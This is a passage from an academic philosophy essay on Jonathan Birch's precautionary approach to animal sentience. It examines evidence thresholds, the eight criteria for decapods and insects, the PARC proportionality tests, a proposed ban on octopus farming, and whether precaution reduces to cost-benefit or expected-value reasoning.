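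One can also invent catastrophes by supposing that more kinds of organisms can suffer. In his 2017 reply to commentators, Birch says that if bacteria are sentient, his own immune system kills billions of sentient beings every day, and it is hard to see why anyone should worry about commercial fishing. If plants are sentient, growing crops might be even worse than producing meat. He thinks people should set a standard of evidence and apply it rigorously, rather than casually dismiss these possibilities.

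An evidence requirement answers Manson's objection but only part of Sunstein's. Sunstein already assumed that a risk needs some scientific plausibility, and some of the harms he cites, such as pollution from burning coal, are well documented. The requirement helps against his objection only where the harms of precautions are speculative.

### Ignoring negligible risks

The simplest evidence requirement would be a minimum probability. Carter and Peterson (2014) write in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that it is widely accepted that any reasonable precautionary principle needs a de minimis rule, a rule to ignore sufficiently improbable risks. The US Food and Drug Administration argued for such a rule in the 1980s because very many substances can in principle cause cancer, but many of them are extremely unlikely to do so in the quantities people use. The lifetime cancer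 risk from certain food additives is about 1 in 19 billion.

The difficulty is that the probability itself may be uncertain. Suppose a scientist estimates the probability that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that her estimate is right. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so the risk looks smaller because she might be wrong. Carter and Peterson think this result is clearly wrong, and that any plausible way of combining the two uncertainties will have a similar problem.

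They may be too pessimistic. The scientist could average over all the figures that might be correct. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is one in a billion and a 99 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand, the average is very close to one in a thousand, so her doubt has raised her estimate of the risk, as it should. But she can only do this if she can say what the possible figures are and how likely each one is. Toxicologists may be able to supply such numbers, but numbers for the sentience of a crab or a jellyfish would be much more arbitrary, because experts disagree about what sentience requires. A bar that specifies the evidence required, rather than a probability, does not need these numbers.

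### Birch's bar of 2017 and its revision

Under the bar Birch proposed in 2017, a single credible indicator of sentience, found in one species by a proper experiment, is enough to bring the whole order under animal protection law. Birch is strict about what makes an indicator credible. The animal's central nervous system has to combine information about an injury with information about its other needs or its surroundings, in a way that lets it respond flexibly. Reflexes are not enough on their own, and neither are nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damaging stimuli. He bases this requirement on a view about what unpleasant feelings are for. An injured animal may do best to flee, to tend the wound or to carry on as normal, and feeling bad could be how it weighs the injury's seriousness against its other needs. Hermit crabs that weigh the quality of a shell against an electric shock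 fit this description.

The experiment must also give a statistically significant result, a requirement that has more to do with how interest groups behave than with the philosophy of science. In 2005, a scientific panel advising the European Union put decapods in the category of animals that can clearly feel pain, which Birch thinks overstated the evidence available at the time. The British bioscience sector replied in 2009 that "extensive studies" had found no evidence that decapods perceive pain. There had been no extensive studies, and the most recent experiments had found some evidence. Each side had an interest in the outcome and a reason to doubt the other. Birch wants a standard that both can accept, so he rejects Heather Browning's proposal to admit anecdotes from several reliable observers. He grants that such anecdotes can be good evidence elsewhere, but in a legal dispute the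 other side will always question the observer.

His discussion of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, shows how much the evidence requirement excludes. If an experimenter squirts particles at a *Stentor*, it bends away, then reverses the beating of its tiny hairs, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The biologist Vance Tartar noticed that recently fed ones tended to put up with the disturbance, while hungry ones were more likely to leave at once. This looks a little like the trade-offs in hermit crabs. But *Stentor* does not meet the requirement, because this is one observer's impression and the difference might be mechanical, if feeding gets in the way of detaching.

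Several commentators thought Birch still required too little evidence. Culum Brown and Jon Mallatt asked for at least two indicators, in case one type of experiment was flawed. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, argued that the required evidence is so slight that the problems of induction, and of choosing between theories that fit the same data, might overwhelm it. Leadbeater, by contrast, wanted to presume that every animal is sentient unless strong evidence shows otherwise. Birch rejects this because nobody has clear standards for evidence that an animal is not sentient.

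He made three changes to his proposals. First, if an order has only one indicator, or if its evidence is in dispute, a government may commission urgent research and review the matter soon, instead of protecting the animals immediately. If the research finds nothing significant either way, the presumption is that the government should protect them. The second change, which Brown suggested, makes it easier for an order to qualify. Once two orders have qualified, a third can qualify without any experiments of its own if standard methods for reconstructing evolutionary relationships indicate that its members are probably sentient too. Evidence from the orders that contain carp and salmon could therefore cover a very large group of fishes. Finally, in response to a commentator named Paez, he specified that protection means including cost-effective welfare measures in any law that affects how people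 treat the animals, whether in food production, research, conservation or recreation.

### What makes something a sentience candidate

The 2024 framework replaces the single experimental result with two conditions for being a sentience candidate. There must be a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and the evidence must be rich enough to guide precautions. The second condition is practical. The first is partly ethical, so two people could agree about all the experiments and still disagree about whether a creature meets it.

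Imagine that biologists find a deep-sea worm with a complex nervous system. Sentience might be a realistic possibility, but nobody would know what hurts the worm or what would help it. Birch considered counting such species as sentience candidates but decided against it, because the category is meant to start discussions of precautions based on evidence. Where the evidence is too thin, he thinks people should urgently gather more instead of guessing. This matters for paralysis because a precaution based on a guess may cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

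The newer approach is also more selective about decapods. In 2017, evidence from hermit crabs was enough to cover the whole order. Birch now counts only the adults of one suborder, which includes crabs and lobsters, as sentience candidates. He treats the other suborder, the prawns, as an investigation priority.

Meeting the conditions creates a duty to take proportionate precautions, which is a much weaker requirement than a ban. Birch imagines that scientists find enough evidence to make microscopic dust mites sentience candidates, and says people might still decide that no proportionate measure would help the mites. He also says the duty arises "at minimum" for sentience candidates, which leaves room for people such as Jains to extend it to all living things. He makes no such allowance for people who would wait until sentience was certain or highly probable, because he thinks they are licensing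 negligence. The conditions therefore identify the beings that a whole society can reasonably agree to consider, and individuals remain free to worry about others.

### Five criteria out of eight

Birch's review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government was published in 2021, between the two proposals. Its framework has eight criteria, which Fischer and colleagues describe in full. Four concern the nervous system: the animal has nociceptors, it has brain regions that integrate information from different senses, pathways connect the two, and painkillers or similar compounds change its response to harm. The other four concern behaviour: the animal trades off harm against reward, protects its injuries flexibly, learns new ways to avoid harmful stimuli, and seeks out painkillers when injured. If scientists have high or very high confidence that a group of animals meets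 at least five of the eight, the evidence counts as strong enough for lawmakers to treat the group as sentient.

The threshold of five criteria is not a natural dividing line. Unconscious humans meet all four criteria about the nervous system, so they are only one short. Fischer and colleagues accept that an animal could meet five criteria without being sentient, and stress that nobody has claimed that meeting five raises the probability of sentience above a particular value, such as 50 per cent. The threshold is supposed to identify cases that warrant precautions, so it has to allow some false positives.

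They defend this requirement with a historical precedent. In 1970, the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to all warm-blooded animals, including birds. They calculate that, on the evidence published by 1969, birds met only three of the criteria with high or very high confidence, and two more with lower confidence. Today, adult insects in two orders, one that includes cockroaches and termites and another that includes flies and mosquitoes, meet six each. If Congress was right to protect birds on weaker evidence, five criteria should be enough now.

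An obvious objection is that birds were more likely to be sentient in the first place, whatever the experiments had shown. Fischer and colleagues reply that this was far from obvious at the time. Behaviourism was still influential in psychology, and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, a part of the brain that birds lack. This is a fair reply about the legislators of 1970, but readers today may approve of the decision partly because later research supported it. The law also left out birds used in research and agriculture. The precedent therefore supports cheap measures better than it supports regulating every fly laboratory or insect farm.

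Fischer and colleagues also want the framework to produce fewer false positives without missing many more sentient animals. At present it treats a trait that an animal has been shown to lack the same as one nobody has looked for, giving no credit for either. They would count evidence that a trait is absent as weakening the case for precaution. They would also give some criteria more weight than others. For example, seeking out painkillers might be worth two points and learning to avoid harm one. Weak evidence might earn a quarter of the available points.

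Fischer and colleagues' remaining proposal is to use what biologists know about evolution instead of scoring each order separately. Nobody has data on nociceptors in fleas, for example, but fleas are close relatives of flies, and every insect studied so far has genes for some of the relevant molecules, so it is reasonable to treat this as some evidence that fleas have nociceptors. Other traits appear and disappear within a single order, so finding one in one species is little evidence that the rest have it. They expect their proposed changes to affect which precautions are appropriate for insects, but probably not whether any are.

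### Can a bar stay neutral between theories of consciousness?

All of these bars depend on a judgement about what counts as evidence, which Lakhany argues creates a dilemma for Birch. Birch includes biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, among the positions that reasonable people can hold. But his working criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms because they lack evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant to consciousness. Lakhany argues that a neutral standard would therefore admit every living thing and provide no guidance, while restricting the standard to scientific evidence would be the kind of theoretical commitment that the framework was supposed to avoid.

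Birch could partly answer the biopsychist by appealing to the requirement that evidence be rich enough to design precautions. He could grant that grass might suffer but exclude it from precautions because nobody can say which ones would make it suffer less. He would then be excluding grass for a practical reason, without taking a side about consciousness. A biopsychist might respond that a plant's reactions to drought or cutting show well enough what is bad for it. To reject this, Birch would have to say that such reactions are no guide to suffering, which is a claim about sentience rather than practicality.

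Birch's remarks on *Stentor* also suggest that the bar cannot be entirely neutral. He writes that if good experiments found several credible indicators in single-celled organisms, people would have to either give the organisms some legal protection or strike those indicators off the list because creatures without nervous systems have them. He isn't sure which he would choose. Anyone who struck them off would be using a prior belief about which creatures are sentient to decide what counts as evidence.

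Lakhany is right, then, that a useful bar favours some views of sentience over others. How much this matters depends on what the bar is for. To prevent paralysis, it only has to exclude enough possibilities, and it can do this while remaining acceptable to people with many different theories of consciousness. But it does not give everyone whom Birch considers reasonable common ground, because the biopsychist has to accept a public standard that she thinks is mistaken. She can still act on her own view in private, as Birch allows the Jains to do. The book's more ambitious idea is a "meta-consensus" among scientists about the neural systems that sentience requires. Daniel West's commentary on doing without one, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026), is part of the exchange that followed Birch's précis of the book. The journal lists no reply by Birch to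 either critic.

### Sharp bars and sliding bars

Even people who agree about the evidence may dislike a sharp cut-off. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Suppose that similar experiments on two orders of animals give p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. Under the 2017 bar, thousands of species in the first order would gain protection and those in the second would not, although the evidence is practically the same. The cut-off could also change. Some psychologists have proposed lowering it to 0.005, and Birch acknowledges that Elwood's results would not meet that standard. If scientists adopted it, he says, the bar should change too, and someone would have to repeat the experiments with larger samples. Crabs could then fall below the bar even though the evidence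 about them had not changed.

Carter and Peterson find a similar problem in any rule that uses separate thresholds for how probable a risk is and how sure people are of that probability. Under such a rule, people may ignore a risk that falls just below the probability threshold if the estimate is just reliable enough to trust. But they may not ignore a far less probable risk whose estimate is very slightly less reliable, which seems the wrong way round.

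Birch makes the steps between categories smaller by adding intermediate ones, such as urgent research (2017) and investigation priorities (2024), but each addition creates another boundary to argue about. Alternatively, precautions could strengthen gradually with the evidence. Carranza Pinedo (2026) addresses this relationship in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*. On a simple graded scheme, a little evidence might justify funding research, more might justify a code of practice, and strong evidence might justify a ban on live boiling. Two orders with nearly equal evidence would get nearly equal treatment.

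A fully graded scheme has no cut-off at the bottom, though, so invented catastrophes would count again. Each would get only a little weight, but people can invent any number of them and make them as terrible as they like. A government would probably need some minimum standard of evidence, even if it gave graded weight to everything above that minimum.

The bar could also vary with the stakes. Fischer and colleagues hold that very little evidence should be enough when precautions cost almost nothing, and that expensive precautions need more. This seems right, and a fixed bar can't account for it. But people may disagree about the stakes. In an example from Carter and Peterson, a construction project in Alaska threatens a species of salmon. The environmental regulator considers the loss severe and so would act on slight evidence, while the construction company considers it minor and demands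 much more. The two sides must agree on how bad the loss would be before they can apply a bar that depends on it. Birch wanted a bar that scientists, food companies and animal welfare groups could all accept despite their different interests, and a sliding bar would give them another thing to disagree about. Setting it would also require comparing harms and costs, much as an expected-value calculation does.

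### Do the harms of precautions have to clear the same bar?

The 2017 bar and the eight criteria apply only to evidence of sentience, not to evidence that a precaution will do harm. Birch says a competing risk of catastrophe must be "credible" to create a conflict, but he does not say how much evidence that takes.

If claims about competing harms needed no evidence, anyone who disliked a precaution could block it by naming a disaster it might cause. If they needed much stronger evidence than claims about sentience, the principle would rarely lead to paralysis, but only because it was biased towards animals from the start. That bias might be justified when deciding whether to stun crabs, where overlooking pain is plainly the worse mistake. It would be harder to justify in medicine, where a precaution could kill a patient.

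Comparable standards of evidence seem fairest, and they remove some conflicts. Klein imagines that research on decapods could lead to a cure for cancer. That possibility alone would not count against restricting the research unless somebody had evidence that it was likely to help. But as Steel pointed out about fixed thresholds in general, there may be equally good evidence for a precaution's side effects. For example, the surgeons who withheld anaesthetic from newborn babies had real reasons to worry about the drugs.

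It is also unclear what would make the standards comparable. The indicators for pain can't be used to judge whether a regulation will delay a drug. Probabilities would provide a common measure, but Birch's bar was attractive partly because it didn't require them. Two risks can also be supported in different ways. Carter and Peterson compare an activity known to have a 30 per cent chance of wiping out a salmon species with one that has an 80 per cent chance according to a weakly justified estimate. They note that choosing which to restrict requires a further principle. Precautions about sentience often involve a similar choice. An official may know fairly accurately what a stunning rule would cost, while any estimate of the probability that crabs feel pain depends on a few experiments and a disputed theory.

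A stricter evidence requirement would remove more conflicts, but Turner and Hartzell warn that a precautionary principle with too strict a requirement no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was designed for. Fruit flies, for example, belong to one of the orders that meet six of the eight criteria, and research on them has well-documented medical value. A government could exclude them by requiring seven criteria, but it would then be choosing the threshold to get the answer it wanted. If it keeps the current threshold, it has to decide how much delay to medical research the flies' possible suffering would justify, and it cannot work that out from the number of criteria they meet.

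## Whether proportionality tests are cost-benefit analysis under another name

Birch wants people to settle questions like the one about fruit flies by applying his four PARC tests of proportionality. If applying the tests just means weighing a precaution's costs against its benefits, premise 5 of the dilemma is true of his framework.

### The four tests and their order

Birch's tests are questions for people to discuss in a fixed order: permissibility-in-principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. He thinks this order will work best, and he doesn't offer the tests as a definition of "proportionate".

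A precaution is permissible in principle if it could be part of an ethically acceptable response in the right circumstances. Few options should fail this test. Governments may restrict many human rights for a good enough reason, as they did during the COVID-19 lockdowns, so a precaution that restricts one of these rights can still pass. But international law treats some rights as absolute, including freedom from torture, slavery and medical experimentation without consent, and Birch rules out any precaution that violates one of them. A legal precaution can also fail on moral grounds. For example, people might find compulsory vaccination so unethical that they reject it without comparing it with other options.

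A precaution is adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, the one that reduces the risk most is adequate. Birch declines to set a general threshold, such as a 10 per cent chance of harm, because he thinks any such figure would be arbitrary.

A precaution is reasonably necessary if it imposes no costs or harms beyond those reasonably necessary to achieve adequacy. In 2018, for example, the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides that scientists had linked to the collapse of bee colonies. It could have banned all neonicotinoids, or even all synthetic pesticides, but considered this excessive for the threat. Birch takes no position on whether the EU was right.

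Finally, a precaution is consistent if people can reconcile it with how they treat other risks, including any new risks that the precaution creates.

In Birch's diagram of the procedure, policy-makers and their advisers first draw up a shortlist of feasible options and consult the public about it. A citizens' panel then meets for six days. It hears from experts and interested groups, votes on each test in turn, and votes again on its final recommendations. The panel sets aside any option that fails a test, and options that pass all four count as proportionate. Costs can affect the result even before the panel meets, since officials may not consider a very expensive option feasible.

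### How the panel would use probabilities and cost-benefit analyses

The panel would not calculate expected values. Birch points out that people have their own degrees of belief about sentience but do not agree on precise probabilities. He wants experts to describe risks in words with standard meanings, like those in a "probability yardstick" that British officials have used widely since 2018. On that yardstick, a "remote chance" can be as high as 5 per cent, and a "realistic possibility" begins at 40 per cent, which Birch thinks is too high. His definition of a sentience candidate also requires a realistic possibility, so a minimum of 40 per cent would make it much harder for an animal to qualify.

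Experts would also report their confidence on a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change developed, which runs from very low to very high. An expert might report, with high confidence, that stunning makes a crab much less likely to suffer but leaves a remote chance that it does.

If a cost-benefit analysis already exists, experts can present its results when the panel discusses adequacy and reasonable necessity. Birch objects only to using such analyses to settle conflicts between values. He says their hidden value judgements and subjective probabilities should never "dictate the policy response" without proper scrutiny. The procedure differs from cost-benefit analysis because nobody has to accept the analyst's conclusion. But a panel that found the analysis convincing would reach the same verdict as the analyst. Whether the verdicts can differ depends on how the panel must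 treat costs under the tests.

### Choosing the cheapest precaution and choosing whether to take one

Steel's efficiency requirement is a simpler rule about costs. In a passage that Birch quotes in his 2017 reply to commentators, Steel says that precautions should minimise the threat while "keeping negative side effects to as minimal a level as possible". Read literally, this is hard to satisfy, because reducing a threat further often means accepting more side effects. Steel's book gives a clearer version, which is to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass his consistency requirement. This rule compares precautions with each other, but not with doing nothing.

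This is cost-effectiveness, and it can conflict with cost-benefit analysis. Suppose again that boiling a sentient crab alive does 20 units of harm. Training a company's staff to kill crabs faster would cost 0.2 units per crab and prevent half the harm. An electric stunner would cost 1 unit per crab and prevent 90 per cent of the harm. A slow manual method would also prevent 90 per cent but cost 2 units.

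Suppose the government has decided that companies must prevent at least 90 per cent of the harm. A cost-effectiveness analyst rejects the training because it prevents too little, then chooses the stunner because it is cheaper than the manual method. She doesn't need to know how likely crabs are to be sentient. A cost-benefit analyst does, because he subtracts the cost of each option from the expected harm it prevents:

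| Probability that crabs are sentient | Do nothing | Training | Stunner | Manual method | Option with the highest net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.1 | −0.82 | −1.82 | Do nothing |
| 5% | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.1 | Training |
| 20% | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | Stunner |

The cost-benefit analyst favours the stunner only if the probability is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, he rejects the government's target and recommends training. At 1 per cent, he recommends no precaution. The cost-effectiveness analyst recommends the stunner in all three cases.

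So limiting precautions to cost-effective ones, as the Rio Declaration does, need not make a precautionary principle agree with cost-benefit analysis. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, describes the core idea of precaution as including the judgement that protecting health and the environment "trumps" economic efficiency. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven that is not limited to cost-effective measures, and takes this as a sign that it can conflict with cost-benefit analysis. But a principle that has this limit can also conflict with cost-benefit analysis, as in the stunner example at 5 per cent. The limit prevents a conflict only if "cost-effective" is used in the different, looser sense of "worth the cost".

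Birch's test of reasonable necessity mostly serves the same purpose as Steel's efficiency requirement. Both rule out unnecessary burdens once somebody has decided how much protection to provide. The panel makes that decision when it applies the adequacy test, which has no equivalent in Steel's efficiency requirement.

### Two requirements called consistency

Birch credits Steel with showing why consistency matters, but Birch's own consistency test covers more than whether a principle forbids the precaution it supports. His panel would ask whether evidence, rather than prejudice, explains why the law protects some animals better than others. It would also look for conflicts between current policies. In summer 2020, for example, the British government encouraged people to eat in restaurants while preparing for a second wave of COVID-19.

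The panel would also consider past policies. According to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, the EU expects precautions to be comparable in scope and nature to existing measures in equivalent areas. Birch thinks that making this a basic condition favours the status quo, especially when the evidence is changing quickly. He would let the panel break with precedent for good reasons.

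The two requirements overlap where a precaution creates a new threat. Birch says the new threat should not be serious enough to justify undoing the precaution. His example is closing schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that closures could do catastrophic harm to children through lost education, isolation and abuse. They concluded that precaution favoured keeping schools open. Britain kept them open during its lockdown in November 2020 but closed them in January 2021, when the Alpha variant was spreading rapidly.

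Under Steel's requirement, a version of the principle that counted against closing schools could not also recommend closing them. Birch would have the panel first look for a response proportionate to both risks. If there was none, the panel would have to judge which risk was more severe. That means comparing the benefits of closing schools with the costs, even if nobody puts a number on either.

Steel's requirement also involves some comparison. He argues that a principle against catastrophes can support a carbon tax to limit climate change, because the tax would not itself be a catastrophe. It is estimated to cost between 1 and 3.5 per cent of global output by 2050. But somebody has to decide how large an economic loss would be catastrophic. Boyer (2019), in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds Steel's account convincing overall, but notes that applying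 it requires value judgements.

### A ban on octopus farming

Birch favours licensing most new kinds of animal farming rather than banning them. A company would get a licence only if it followed a code of good practice on animal welfare, and if no code existed, it would have to pay independent experts to write one. He makes an exception for octopus farming, where he thinks a ban would be proportionate because farms are very unlikely to be able to give octopuses decent lives.

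Octopuses are usually solitary, and are aggressive and territorial around each other. Crowding stresses them and makes them likely to injure each other. Some stressed octopuses eat their own arms. Their skin is soft, so they can also hurt themselves on hard surfaces when they flee. Aquariums keep them in separate tanks with shelter and mental stimulation, but Birch thinks a farm that did so could not make money. Octopus farming is not yet an established industry, though companies are trying to start one in Spain, Japan, Mexico, Chile and China. Birch does not sort these reasons under the four tests, though they can be sorted that way.

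A ban is permissible in principle because commercial freedom, which it restricts, is not an absolute right. The panel would hear from experts about the likely costs of a ban, but it would only have to decide whether a ban could ever be justified. It would not yet weigh the costs against the benefits.

A ban is also adequate, since it would prevent all suffering on octopus farms. It is harder to say whether licensing would be adequate too, because that depends on how much suffering is acceptable. Birch tells panels to remember that people's way of life requires them to tolerate some risks, such as those of driving. People tolerate those risks because they would lose a great deal by giving up cars. They would lose very little by never farming octopuses, so they have less reason to accept the suffering. The panel is therefore weighing costs against benefits when it decides what is acceptable.

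Birch does something similar when he compares octopuses with insects. Insect farms might provide sustainable protein, which is a reason to allow them cautiously. Octopuses are predators, so farmers would have to feed them fish, and he sees no reason to give octopus farming the same permission. This argument makes sense only if the benefits of an activity affect how much risk people should accept from it.

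Reasonable necessity is less straightforward. Even if no octopus farm could be both adequate and profitable, a ban would not be the only option, because the government could instead require farms to provide individual tanks like those in aquariums. That rule would protect octopuses about as well as a ban and restrict companies less, since a company that found an affordable way to comply could go ahead. A strict reading of the test therefore favours the rule. Birch could reply that the industry would press the government to relax it. Any law of this kind may also be somewhat crude. Klein predicted in 2017 that laws based on the precautionary principle would probably lack the "fineness of grain" that people would hope for. In this test, the panel compares the costs of adequate precautions, as in cost-effectiveness analysis, but does not ask whether adequacy is worth its cost.

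Consistency depends mainly on how a ban on octopus farming compares with the treatment of other farm animals. Birch argues that people who accept the farming of mammals and birds under certain welfare standards should accept the farming of other animals under equivalent standards. He expects octopus farms to fail those standards, so a ban would be consistent. Someone might object that many chicken farms fail them too, but the panel could then recommend better protection for chickens and still ban octopus farming. The panel would also have to consider whether a ban would lead fishers to catch more wild octopuses, which would involve comparing harms. However, the comparison with other farm animals would not require it to weigh the ban's costs against its benefits.

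Bounded precaution therefore forbids octopus farming without forbidding the alternative. But a cost-benefit analyst would probably recommend the ban too, because the evidence that octopuses are sentient is relatively strong, their suffering on farms might be severe, and a ban would put few people out of work. So this case does not show that bounded precaution can override expected value.

The two approaches would be easier to tell apart if octopus farming became so profitable that its expected benefits exceeded the expected suffering. The four tests would allow a panel either to ban it anyway, because it fails the welfare standards for mammals and birds, or to permit it, because such large profits make more suffering acceptable.

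### Balancing in constitutional law

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use similar tests when a law restricts a constitutional right. The law must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, and restrict the right no more than necessary. Finally, the judges consider whether the law's benefits are worth the burden on the people whose right it restricts.

A law can fail the last step even after passing all the others. Suppose stunning prevents 95 per cent of the suffering in crab slaughter, and the only way to prevent the rest is to ban the sale of crabs. The ban has a legitimate aim, it works, and nothing milder would achieve as much. Judges might still reject it because the extra reduction in suffering is too small to justify closing every crab business.

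The PARC tests have no separate step for this. If a panel decided that no crab suffering was acceptable, only the ban would be adequate. The panel could avoid recommending it either by accepting some suffering or by deciding that such an expensive ban was not "reasonably" necessary. Birch uses the word this way when he discusses the large numbers of insects killed by driving. He predicts that an inclusive, democratic process would not consider a ban on driving reasonably necessary. But only a ban would stop cars from killing insects. It seems unreasonable because people would lose too much.

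Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the more extreme example of razing London to prevent the deaths of the insects and other animals that die there every year. Surely no ordinary citizens' panel would think this proportionate, but they ask why not, since London contains far more animals than people. A panel could answer that human interests matter more, or that destroying a city would be wrong whatever it achieved. If it answered that the harm to people would be too great, it would be balancing.

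Balancing does not require a single numerical scale. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has proposed that judges grade both the restriction of a right and the reasons for it as light, moderate or serious. Preventing serious suffering in crabs could then justify a light burden on fishmongers without anyone having to convert one into the other. People often make comparisons like this. Almost everyone would rather miss a train than break a leg, but few could say how many missed trains would be as bad as a broken leg.

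Rough grades are less useful for harder cases. If research on fruit flies might cause serious suffering and restricting it might cause serious delays to medicine, the grades do not settle which matters more. They also leave out probability, so someone has to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of serious suffering should count as serious, moderate or light. If she lowers the grade to reflect the probability, her reasoning comes close to an expected value calculation.

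A method can consider more than money and still be cost-benefit analysis. According to EMFs.info, the EU guidance says that examining the costs and benefits of a precaution is "not simply an economic cost-benefit analysis" because it includes matters such as public acceptance. But a cost-benefit analyst could also include public acceptance in the calculation. The more important difference is that balancing needs no common scale, though this difference is only procedural.

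### Who or what sets the level of protection

According to Fischer and colleagues, it is a truism that people should avoid excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, and its practical implications depend on which risks are excessive. Under the PARC tests, the panel settles much of this question by deciding what is "acceptable" and "reasonably necessary". Whether the tests differ from cost-benefit analysis depends largely on how the panel makes these decisions.

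The panel could set the level of protection by comparing the costs and benefits of every possible one. Ng's advice to be more cautious when the benefits of precaution are high relative to its costs suggests this approach. In the crab example, with a 5 per cent chance that crabs are sentient, the panel would find that preventing half of the harm was worth the cost but preventing 90 per cent was not. It would therefore judge that preventing half was adequate and choose the training. If panels always set the level this way, the tests would give the same verdicts as cost-benefit analysis, and the reduction objection would be right.

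Alternatively, the panel could require the same protection for crabs at slaughter as the law requires for vertebrates. It might then choose the stunner even if cost-benefit analysis favoured the training. This gives the tests some independent content without a common scale for suffering and money. But legislators may have considered farmers' costs when they set the standards for vertebrates, so the panel would be relying on their earlier compromises. It would also need a suitable comparison, which would be hard to find for a decision about deleting an AI system.

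Ignoring costs entirely would sometimes give absurd results. Birch says that if no permissible option reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the adequate option is the one that reduces it most. Suppose doctors treating an unresponsive patient want to reduce the risk of suffering by 90 per cent but cannot. One treatment reduces it by 80 per cent and costs 1 unit, while another reduces it by 81 per cent and costs 100. Taken literally, Birch's rule makes only the more expensive treatment adequate. The test of reasonable necessity does not obviously help, because the extra 99 units are necessary to achieve adequacy. Most people would choose the cheaper treatment, but to do so they would have to weigh the extra cost against the small improvement.

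Some losses might also count for less than they would in a cost-benefit analysis. Birch considers shrimp breeders who practise eyestalk ablation (removing an eyestalk) and might protest that they would go out of business without it. He notes that some breeders seem to manage without the practice. Critics might also say that strict licensing would stifle innovation. Birch replies that governments should encourage innovation that does not create serious risks to animal welfare, and that losing some ethically risky innovation is not a good reason to avoid licensing. A standard cost-benefit analysis would count the lost profits in full. A panel that agreed with Birch could therefore reach a different verdict, but the difference would come from his views about which losses matter, and the four tests do not require a panel to share those views.

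A further difficulty is that when many animals need protection, it might be too costly to make every proportionate attempt to prevent suffering, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe. A government might find that separate precautions for crabs, octopuses and insects all passed the PARC tests, but that it could afford only one. The tests do not rank the precautions that pass, whereas cost-benefit analysis can if the analyst is able to estimate the costs and benefits.

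The clearest way the tests can override expected value is by ruling out violations of absolute rights. Birch would reject a precaution that violated one of these rights even if it had the highest expected value. Premise 2 of the dilemma is therefore false of his framework, because something other than a credible risk of harm can rule out an option. But this rule protects people from excessive precautions, and it does not help a crab or an octopus when protecting it has a lower expected value than leaving it unprotected.

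A demanding standard of adequacy would help such an animal, but Birch's approach might not produce one. In a commentary on the book, Adenitire (2026) warns that seeking consensus among people with very different ethical views could leave animals with only the minimal protection that everyone can accept. But Birch says the acceptable level of risk should depend partly on people's attitudes towards risk, so a very cautious panel could choose the stunner at a 5 per cent chance of sentience, even though it costs more than the expected harm it prevents. That choice would depart from cost-benefit analysis, but the panel would need a reason to be so cautious, and the four tests do not provide one.

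## Whether expected value already explains what precaution recommends

If a citizens' panel spends more on protecting crabs than preventing the expected harm is worth, it needs a reason for being so cautious. Ng would say that a sensible precautionary principle never requires such spending. He thinks people should be cautious about a risk when caution has the higher expected value, so in his view precaution and expected-value reasoning do not conflict. Birch concedes that people who always weigh expected costs against expected benefits will reject his principle. Ng calls this concession "misleading, if not almost opposite to the correct position".

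Ng imagines that you have a plane ticket and a friend tells you of a report, only 10 per cent reliable, that someone will plant a time bomb on the flight. Ng would change flights even if the report were only 0.1 per cent reliable, because he considers his life more than a thousand times as important as the inconvenience. He would not give up flying because of the ordinary risk of a crash, which he puts at about one in ten million. He also takes no special care when he buys discounted clothes without trying them on, since a bad fit is a small loss. Expected value explains why he is cautious about the bomb but not about the other two risks.

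Ng reasons about animals in the same way. It is virtually certain that factory-farmed chickens suffer, and people could greatly reduce their suffering at little or no cost. It is less certain that fish and invertebrates can suffer, but reducing their suffering would also cost little, so Ng would assume that they can unless somebody shows with virtual certainty that they cannot. This assumption resembles strong precaution but depends on his claim that the precautions cost little. He accepts scientific research that harms animals, provided the harm is neither unnecessary nor excessive.

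### The probability at which a precaution is worth taking

A formula captures Ng's reasoning, with the same letters as in the stunning example: C for the cost of a precaution, H for the harm it would prevent if the animals are sentient, and p for the probability that they are. Since the precaution has the higher expected value when p × H is greater than C, dividing both sides by H gives the threshold:

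p > C / H

In the bomb example, H is more than 1,000 times C, so the threshold is below 0.1 per cent and even a very unreliable report justifies changing flights.

The formula also shows why a fixed evidence bar cannot always agree with expected value. Suppose an official protects animals whenever the probability of sentience is above 5 per cent. That threshold is right only for precautions that would prevent exactly 20 times as much harm as they cost if the animals are sentient. It is too high for precautions that cost less relative to the harm they would prevent, and too low for those that cost more. Ng therefore suggests that meeting Birch's bar should be enough to justify action, but that governments should sometimes act before the evidence meets it. He thinks the bar should depend on how bad the outcome would be relative to the cost of preventing it.

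Ng also considers what to do when the probability is uncertain. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 90 per cent, and the precaution is worth taking above 0.01 per cent. He argues that the true figure is much more likely to be above that threshold than below it, so a government should act until somebody establishes otherwise beyond reasonable doubt.

His conclusion holds even if the true figure is probably below the threshold, because expected value depends on the average probability. A 1 per cent chance that the probability of sentience is 10 per cent makes the average at least 0.1 per cent, ten times the threshold. Expected value can therefore explain why a government should not wait for certainty before taking a cheap precaution, which is the main point of weak precaution.

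### Three cases

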